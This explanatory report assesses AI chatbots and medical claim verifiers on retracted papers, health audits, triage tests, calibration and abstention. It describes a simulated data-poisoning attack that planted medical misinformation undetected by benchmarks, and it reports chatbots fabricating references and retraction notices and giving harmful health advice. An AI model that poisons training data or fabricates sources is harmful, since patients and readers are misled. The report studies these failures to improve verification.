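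| Chatbot | August 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Suspected a parody or hoax | Said it "contributes significantly to the field" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Recognised a parody | Found severe flaws but did not clearly call it a fake |
| Copilot | Said the study design appeared robust | Called the findings valuable |
| Gemini | Questioned the methods but missed the parody | Called it a valuable contribution |

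In September, unlike in August, Schmitz submitted all 20 requests in one list, and the chatbots gave each a much shorter answer. The longer task, rather than chance or the new wording, may have caused ChatGPT's reversal. The test also used a single paper, which made no health claim. Its more useful lesson for a verifier is that one good answer is poor evidence of a reliable check, since even the two chatbots that caught the parody in August failed to notice that the paper had no reference list.

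### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A journal retracts a paper when it finds that the results are unreliable, whether because of honest error or misconduct. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached, and its text still reads like any other study. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. The papers included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism.

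For each of the 15 papers, the researchers asked every tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in the overview or list without a warning.

| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
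|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools, which are made specifically for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools may rely on databases that aren't updated often enough. The scoring behind the zeros is strict, since a tool that always failed one of the five questions would get zero even if it answered the rest perfectly. The scoring in the last column is more lenient, because a tool got credit for leaving a paper out even if it had simply failed to find it. When the researchers repeated a question, the rating changed for 3% of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25% of Consensus's.

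Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached each one. A correct answer identified the retracted paper and warned that it had been retracted. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

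Models that can't search do much worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B recognised 16% and DeepSeek R1 recognised 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. These were favourable conditions, because the papers had attracted wide attention online and journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

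The models raised only 28 false alarms in about 48,800 usable answers from titles and abstracts, but most of a model's retraction warnings could still be wrong in practice. If a verifier retrieved 10,000 papers, 10 of them retracted, a model with GPT OSS's detection rate and the average false alarm rate would flag about two of the retracted papers and six sound ones. The models also made up detailed retraction notices to explain their false alarms, including a journal name and a list of offences.

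Models rarely mention a retraction when nobody asks about it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion. None of the reports mentioned the problem.

### What a retraction check can and can't catch

An ordinary program can check for retractions far more reliably than a language model can from memory. It looks up each paper's PubMed number or DOI in PubMed's retraction notices, the publishers' registry Crossref or the Retraction Watch database. It should do this before the model reads the paper, so that retracted findings can't influence the verdict, and again for every paper the answer cites. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools leave retracted papers out or clearly flag them. A general chatbot may need to discuss retracted papers, such as when someone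 asks about Wakefield, so a clear warning is more practical than leaving them out.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well a system handles this:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

If an answer cites ten papers in support and one is retracted, the score is 0.9. An answer with no citations gets a perfect score because the formula then treats the denominator as 1. The formula also gives every supporting paper equal weight, so an answer that relies mainly on one large retracted trial but also cites nine small studies supporting the same claim would still score 0.9. A verifier's developers should therefore also test whether the verdict changes when they remove the retracted paper.

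Removing a retracted study can be difficult because its results may remain in a systematic review. In the earlier example, three inconclusive trials showed a significant benefit when pooled. If journals retracted two of them, only one inconclusive trial would support that benefit. Looking up the review would not reveal the retractions, so the verifier would need to check the studies it includes. Thelwall notes that readers may also find an archived copy of a retracted paper without the notice, or rely on a Wikipedia page that cites the paper.

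Retraction also doesn't prove a claim false. One of the 15 papers in Labenbacher and colleagues' test reported a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The investigators withdrew the paper in 2018 because of faults in how some participants were assigned to diets, and published a new analysis with broadly similar results. A verifier should drop the original paper, look for a corrected version and judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

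The most serious limit is that a retraction check cannot flag a fraudulent study until a journal retracts it, and language models are poor at identifying such studies themselves. When Thelwall asked the three models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, they answered yes for most of them. For articles in the journal *Healthcare*, the figures ranged from 86% with DeepSeek R1 to 99% with Gemma 3. Thelwall examined the alleged errors in 30 articles and found only two plausible cases, so these warnings are almost useless to a verifier.

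Checking who produced a source and how it was published can catch some unreliable papers that have no retraction notice. A program could have discovered that the university named in the bixonimania preprints does not exist and that the preprints had not passed peer review. But publication in a journal is only weak evidence that a paper is reliable. According to Schmitz, Yosemite Sam is still on the editorial boards of two journals, and Osmanovic Thunström says that a peer-reviewed paper went on to cite bixonimania as an emerging condition. A verifier that counted sources would then have found a journal article, two preprints and two blog posts in agreement. It should instead trace the citations to the original data, which in this case described 50 invented patients.

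Evidence from a genuine publisher can also be biased. A private clinic's web page may be an advertisement even if it has a real author, a working address and a long history.

### Falsehoods in the training data

None of these checks can remove what a model has already learned. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. In a collection of a trillion tokens, that share would be ten million tokens.

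The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks developers commonly use to evaluate medical models, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that a model's training data was sound. However, the increase in harm appears to have been modest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The poisoning study was also a simulation, so it shows what an attack could do but not how likely one is.

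Alber and colleagues screened for the errors by comparing the models' output with a biomedical knowledge graph, the kind of database that MedRAGChecker uses. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. That share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful statements were rarer than in the test. According to NYU Langone, where the research took place, the screen works with any language model and can run on consumer hardware in nearly real time.

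A knowledge graph holds only the relations someone has added. It may have no entry for a treatment from last month's trial, and a simple link between a drug and a disease can't show whether a particular dose is safe in pregnancy. If its builders used a paper that a journal later retracted, they have to find and remove the entry based on it.

Basing the verdict on retrieved studies gives some further protection, because falsehoods learned in training then have less influence. Developers can check for remaining influence with the earlier test of reversing a passage's result, but a poisoned model may behave normally on every claim they try and fail on a subject they didn't test.

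## How public chatbots answer health questions and what people do with the answers

Most people don't have a tool built to verify medical claims, so they ask a general chatbot or read the AI summary above their search results. Failure rates in published tests of these tools range from about 2% to 50%, largely because researchers chose different questions and defined failure differently. A good answer can also fail to help if the user leaves out a symptom, misreads the reply or doesn't believe it.

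### Tests of the answers

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 found some of the highest failure rates. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). Answers counted as problematic if they could plausibly lead a lay reader without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm, according to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

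The team wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary patients would probably get fewer bad answers. Some questions were closed, with a set answer, and others were open, typically asking for a list. The open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, perhaps because a request for a list of treatments leaves little room to reply that none works. According to the press release, Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers out of 50, but that figure probably includes the somewhat problematic ones. Otherwise the other four chatbots would have given only 20 highly problematic answers between them, yet the team found no significant difference in quality between the five.

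Newer chatbots did far better on vaccines. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested the free web versions of four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish. Gemini 3 got 88 right (98%), DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87, Copilot got 83 and ChatGPT-5.3 got 77 (86%). All four missed a question about the chickenpox vaccine. The chatbots only had to recognise the right answer among four options, and the questions came from a public website that may have been in their training data. On two open questions, the reviewers judged the answers correct but too vague to be enough on their own.

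Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers sent six chatbots 540 queries about stem cells, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?", and graded the links in the replies. Of the 5,025 links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. About a sixth of the commercial links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells just so they would appear in more searches.

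A chatbot can link to a clinic and still correctly explain that the clinic's treatment is unproven, so 23.4% is not an error rate. The sources chatbots link to also depend on the topic. Clinics have much more to gain from a page about stem cells than from one about a routine vaccine, and *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that the chatbots linked to reputable bodies such as the World Health Organization.

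### Search summaries and a government chatbot

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had contained advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said these patients need the opposite, since many struggle to keep their weight up. Google later removed the summaries for some health searches. These examples show that serious errors occur, but not how often. Jung and colleagues' more systematic comparison with Cochrane reviews also found that consumer tools, including AI Overviews, sometimes contradicted the reviews.

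The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it bases its answers on official sources and that its development involved Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the doctor and journalist Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong. Because one doctor chose the questions, the test can't establish how often the chatbot gives the public wrong answers.

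Relying on official sources protects users from clinics' advertising, but it makes the answers only as accurate as the agencies' pages. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on autism to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot that repeated that page would mislead parents. Legum also reports that censorship of the chatbot began within hours of its launch, so test results from one day may not hold the next.

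### Why the failure rates differ

Researchers have tested chatbots both on judging specific health claims and on giving general advice. In *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four older models whether 2,708 Chinese health claims were true or false. GPT-4 was right 87.3% of the time, though always answering "false" would have scored 74.9%. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on general questions about a wrist injury.

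| Test | What the chatbot had to give | What counted against it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A true-or-false verdict | A verdict that differed from the fact-checkers' | 13% (GPT-4) |
| Siebielec and Raciborski | One of four options | The wrong option | 2% to 14% |
| BMJ Group | Closed and open answers | Advice that could plausibly mislead or harm | 50% |
| Simon Fraser University | Answers to yes/no questions | A link to a business selling treatments | 23% of links |
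| *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* | General information | At least one inaccurate or misleading statement | 18% |

The same answers can produce different failure rates depending on how a study defines failure. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a test by Draelos and colleagues, who found that 21.6% to 43.2% of four chatbots' answers were problematic but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. In the wrist study, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The comparison between chatbots is rough because each gave only 11 answers.

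Raters can apply such definitions consistently if they first agree on criteria. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers judged 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain and agreed closely on which were safe (kappa 0.87). The differences between studies are therefore due more to the criteria than to careless rating.

Most researchers send their questions through the API, the connection that developers use, rather than through ChatGPT as the public does, because typing into ChatGPT is much slower. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent the same 50 patients' questions both ways. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of its replies and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT did so in 52% and the API in 77%. The medical content of the answers differed much less.

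When Pu and colleagues put the same question to GPT-5.4 twice through the same route, the two answers shared, on average, only 17% to 18% of the web pages they cited. An audit of links that asks each question once may therefore be a poor guide to the links the next user will see.

### Why one health chatbot's emergency score is hard to interpret

ChatGPT Health is a mode of ChatGPT with health-specific training that can use a person's medical records. OpenAI introduced it in January 2026 and made it more widely available in the United States in July. Pu and colleagues found its medical content almost indistinguishable from that of standard ChatGPT, but they tested it without the feature most likely to make a difference, access to medical records.

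A study in *Nature Medicine* by Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That percentage represents 33 of 64 answers, which came from only four written cases in 16 versions each. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on one version of each case, presented in several formats. It did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

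| Question and answer format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, one letter | 21% |

The answer format affects the results, though not always in the same direction. Free-text answers did worst in this test, but every failure was advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department. In an earlier test on a different asthma case, free-text answers did best. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers but chose the emergency option only 4 times in 25 when it had to pick a letter.

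These results make 51.6% a doubtful estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since a few hours' delay can be dangerous in severe asthma. Chatbots can also err towards too much care. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that they recognised most psychiatric emergencies but tended to recommend more urgent care than the less serious cases needed.

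### What ChatGPT told real users

Real chat histories can show what people ask about in private, which invented cases can't. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. The researchers could read exactly what ChatGPT had written, unlike the doctors in the bromide case. A Gemini model scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less.

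For people who had revealed something relevant in earlier conversations, the judge also scored the replies again with that information.

| Country | All health conversations | Users with a known history, reply judged alone | Same conversations, history considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

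Advice to fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder weeks earlier. The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Some of the increase may have occurred simply because the judge had more text in which to find reasons for concern. Scoring the replies against a random user's history would show how much.

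The study measured risk, and the number of these people who came to harm is unknown. One of the researchers found a specific fault in each of the 128 high-risk conversations they read, but faults are easy to find in replies that a judge has already flagged. Sixty-one of the conversations contained incorrect or harmful advice, and 56 lacked a needed referral to a professional. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed.

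The share of ChatGPT conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and hold longer conversations. Longer conversations could by themselves raise the share, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being high-risk, 5% of one-reply conversations would be high-risk, compared with 23% of five-reply conversations.

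### When people use a capable model and still get the wrong answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, assessed models' medical knowledge separately from what people learned by using them. The 1,298 participants in the UK were given medical scenarios written by doctors and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

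| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they often didn't tell the model all the symptoms in their scenario. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. Many people therefore saw a relevant condition but didn't choose it, perhaps because the model had listed it beside several wrong ones.

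All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. But a more knowledgeable model would not have fixed the main problem, since these models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. A verifier that is accurate on complete claims could fail in the same way if people submit incomplete ones.

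People also find it hard to tell which answers are good. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated every model they saw favourably, with little difference between the models. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors had rated those answers more accurate and complete. Ten people, most of them students or graduates in Europe, are far too few to represent the public. But if the pattern is common, users will tend to prefer simpler answers over more accurate and complete ones.

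People don't necessarily follow chatbot advice that gets good ratings. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that people were less inclined to follow a chatbot than a doctor. Most of the studies asked what people intended to do. Even *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, which covers 116,890 sessions with the symptom checker Symptomate, recorded only what users planned to do next, and some will have done something else.

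### How AI fact-checks change beliefs

An incorrect AI fact-check can still change what people believe. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed this in an experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans judged political headlines, half of them true, and some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called some true ones false and was unsure about most of the other true ones.

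On average, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people took the uncertainty as a sign that the headline could be true. The same could happen with a medical verifier that returns "not enough information" for an ineffective remedy, especially if it doesn't explain whether the trials are missing or inconclusive. The experiment used political news and a model from 2023, so the size of the effect could be quite different for health claims.

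Conversations with a chatbot can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

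The conversations may have worked because the model could respond to each person's reasons for believing a theory, which a one-word label can't do. Most of the theories were not medical, though some concerned COVID-19, and the team had instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue for the correct side. A chatbot that misclassified a false medical claim as true might argue for it just as persuasively. Measuring the benefit of an AI fact-checker therefore requires testing it on both true and false claims.

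### Doctors and convincing citations

A convincing citation can mislead even doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from a retrieval system built on Llama 4 Scout, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

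The effect depended on whether a doctor thought that at least one citation supported the system's answer:

| Situation | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was usually sensible. On questions that three doctors had rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But in the rare cases where a wrong answer has a convincing source, checking the citation is dangerous because it makes the doctor more confident in the mistake.

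The study did not assign the convincing citations at random. Questions on which a source seems to support a wrong answer may be harder, so some doctors might have changed their minds anyway. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Overreliance could be worse in a busy clinic, because the study required every doctor to commit to an answer before seeing the system's and then assess each source.

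### Differences between languages and groups

Testing a chatbot in one language reveals little about its accuracy in others. Siebielec and Raciborski found high accuracy in Polish, and Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Ernie Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, did equally well on Chinese claims, but neither study asked the same questions in English. *Better to Ask in English* (2023) made that comparison and found that GPT-3.5 gave worse health answers in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English, but that model is long out of date. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four countries differ in much more than language, so the gaps between them don't isolate the effect of language either.

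For people with limited health literacy, a correct answer may be too hard to read. Researchers often measure difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Text with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores at about grade 9, while the usual target for patients is grade 6. In the wrist study, typical answers ranged from grade 8 for ChatGPT 5.5 to grade 11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT Health averaged 7.4 in Pu and colleagues' test. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it penalises "paracetamol" even though most patients know the word, and short sentences that make no sense would score well.

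Models also change their advice depending on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, written as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. Many models discussed the cases with clinicians as a colleague would, but gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. Simpler language helps patients unless it leaves out a treatment they should know about.

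A health chatbot may also serve carers less well than patients. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT Health for all 50 questions, but it did not activate for eight, all of which concerned someone else's health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in three of the four countries they studied, women asked about a child or other dependent far more often than men did. In Nigeria, such questions made up 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's. If ChatGPT Health also fails to activate for such questions outside Pu and colleagues' study, women will miss any benefit from its health training more often than men.

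## How accurate and how cautious a verifier must be

No single accuracy figure can show that a verifier is good enough, because the harm from a wrong verdict can range from wasting a minute of an editor's time to putting someone in hospital. The standard a verifier must meet depends on who acts on its verdicts, how many of the claims are false, and how much harm each kind of mistake can do.

### The same verifier in different places

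Suppose a verifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are false. The verifier flags 90 of the false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, it flags 9 false claims and 99 true ones, and 8% of its flags are right. With f as the share of all claims that are false, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × f) / (sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f))

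| Share of claims that are false | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary posts on a platform might resemble the first row, and the doubtful claims that readers send to a fact-checker might resemble the last. In the first row, most flags are wrong. Catching every false claim would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%, while raising it to half would require a specificity of 99.1%. In the last row, the flags are reliable, but one in ten of the claims that the verifier lets through is false. A developer therefore needs to estimate f for the intended use, because a score from a test set in which half the claims are false is a poor guide to performance on a platform where 1% of posts are false.

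### When to withhold a verdict

A verifier can also abstain, which means withholding its verdict or passing the claim to a person. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 20 times as much as a human review. If the chance of error is p, answering costs 20p on average and review costs 1, so answering is cheaper only when p is below 1/20, or 5%. In general, the verifier should answer when:

chance of error < cost of review / cost of a wrong verdict

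*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. The simple version assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they are wrong 3% of the time, a review costs 1 + (20 × 0.03) = 1.6, and the threshold rises to 8%.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) ranks wrongly supporting a claim as worse than wrongly refuting one. It sets no penalty for abstaining. Never answering would then be the best strategy, so the method also needs a target for how many claims to answer.

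Suppose that wrongly returning "supported" carries a loss of 100 if the evidence refutes the claim and 20 if the evidence is insufficient, while review still carries a loss of 1. A verifier gives a claim a 95% chance of being supported, a 3% chance of having insufficient evidence and a 2% chance of being refuted. The expected loss from answering is (0.02 × 100) + (0.03 × 20) = 2.6, so a person should review the claim despite its 95% chance of being supported. For a claim about throat lozenges with the same probabilities, where the two mistakes might carry losses of 5 and 2, the expected loss is only 0.16, so the verifier should answer.

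A verifier abstains when it is too uncertain to give a verdict. "Not enough information" is itself a verdict about the evidence, and it can be wrong. If a test treats the two as the same, a verifier can answer "not enough information" to every hard claim without its errors being counted.

Two figures describe how well abstention works: coverage, the share of claims that the verifier answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports both for two small open models on medical exam questions. Each model answered the questions on which its first choice was furthest ahead of its second. The table shows the error rates.

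| Coverage | Qwen2.5, English | Qwen2.5, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 57.0% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 53.7% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

Abstention helped Qwen a great deal in English and hardly helped Jais, because Jais was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. No column gets down to 5%. At 20% coverage, Qwen also withheld about two-thirds of the English answers that it would have got right. (The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of language.)

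### Whether a verifier's confidence means anything

The abstention rule needs a believable chance of error. A verifier is well calibrated if, of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence, 90% are right. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

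If a verifier gives 60% of its verdicts with 95% confidence and is right on 85% of them, and gives the other 40% with 70% confidence and is right on 65% of them, its calibration error is (0.6 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.08. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of verdicts in each group.

A common fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. Scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give the top verdict a probability of 0.79. Dividing them by 2 lowers it to 0.59 and leaves the order of the verdicts unchanged. In Mariya's test, Qwen's average confidence in English was 95%, but it was right only 56% of the time. Scaling cut its calibration error from 0.39 to 0.07. Scaling also cut the error for Jais in Arabic from 0.31 to 0.04, but it did so by giving 98% of the answers a confidence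 near 27% or 33%. Those values are close to a blind guess, so they are almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Some newer models are much better calibrated to begin with. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors on general questions of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.34 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 answered 82.8% of 500 medical exam questions correctly, with an average confidence of 80.9%. It was wrong with high confidence on 3.4% of the questions, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o.

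The team then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. The test is somewhat unfair, because a question can contain all the information a doctor needs even when the right answer is missing from the list. Still, GPT-5's average confidence fell only to 69% on questions where every remaining medical answer was wrong, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on claims that no evidence can settle.

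Giving a model an explicit way to abstain helps. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an "abstain" option to medical questions generally raised models' uncertainty more than removing key details did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The effect can depend on wording, however. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, rewording the prompt raised a Claude Sonnet model's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

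Calibration also has to be measured on the task itself. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models' confidence with that of dermatologists on 318 cases. The models' confidence averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and barely changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. The paper advises clinics not to use such scores to decide which answers to trust.

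If a model doesn't provide usable probabilities, developers can ask several models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, as *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* does. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, add that the method can penalise a specialist fact that only one model has learned.

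### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible verdicts that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate holds even if the model is badly calibrated. The developer first runs the verifier on claims with known answers and records 1 minus the probability it gave the right verdict for each claim. With 99 such claims and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If the cut-off is 0.70, the set for a new claim includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.30. Probabilities of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 give a set with one verdict, which the verifier can return. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the set has two verdicts and the claim should go to a person.

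The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new claims come from the same mix as the calibration claims. The new claim's value is then equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 values, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. The developer must also leave the system unchanged after calibration. If the experts labelled the claims wrongly, the sets will reliably contain the wrong answer.

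Mariya found that the sets met their target, to within 0.6 percentage points, in all 24 settings tested. But at a 90% target, a quarter of Qwen's English sets contained every option and so ruled nothing out. The 90% is an average over all sets. When a set contained a single option, that option was right only 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. A verifier that answers only in those cases would therefore be wrong more than 10% of the time, despite its "90% guarantee", so its developer needs to measure the error rate among those answers directly.

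An average can also hide bad results for one subject. Coverage for English microbiology questions was 81%, though there were only 74 questions. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports a larger gap in systems that use surgical video to confirm that the surgeon has a safe view. A 10% limit on false confirmations held overall, but the rate was 17% to 21% for videos on which experts disagreed. Adding a separate limit for those videos cut one system's rate of timely, correct confirmations from 33% to 11%. The same problem could arise with disputed medical claims, which are the ones people are most likely to want checked.

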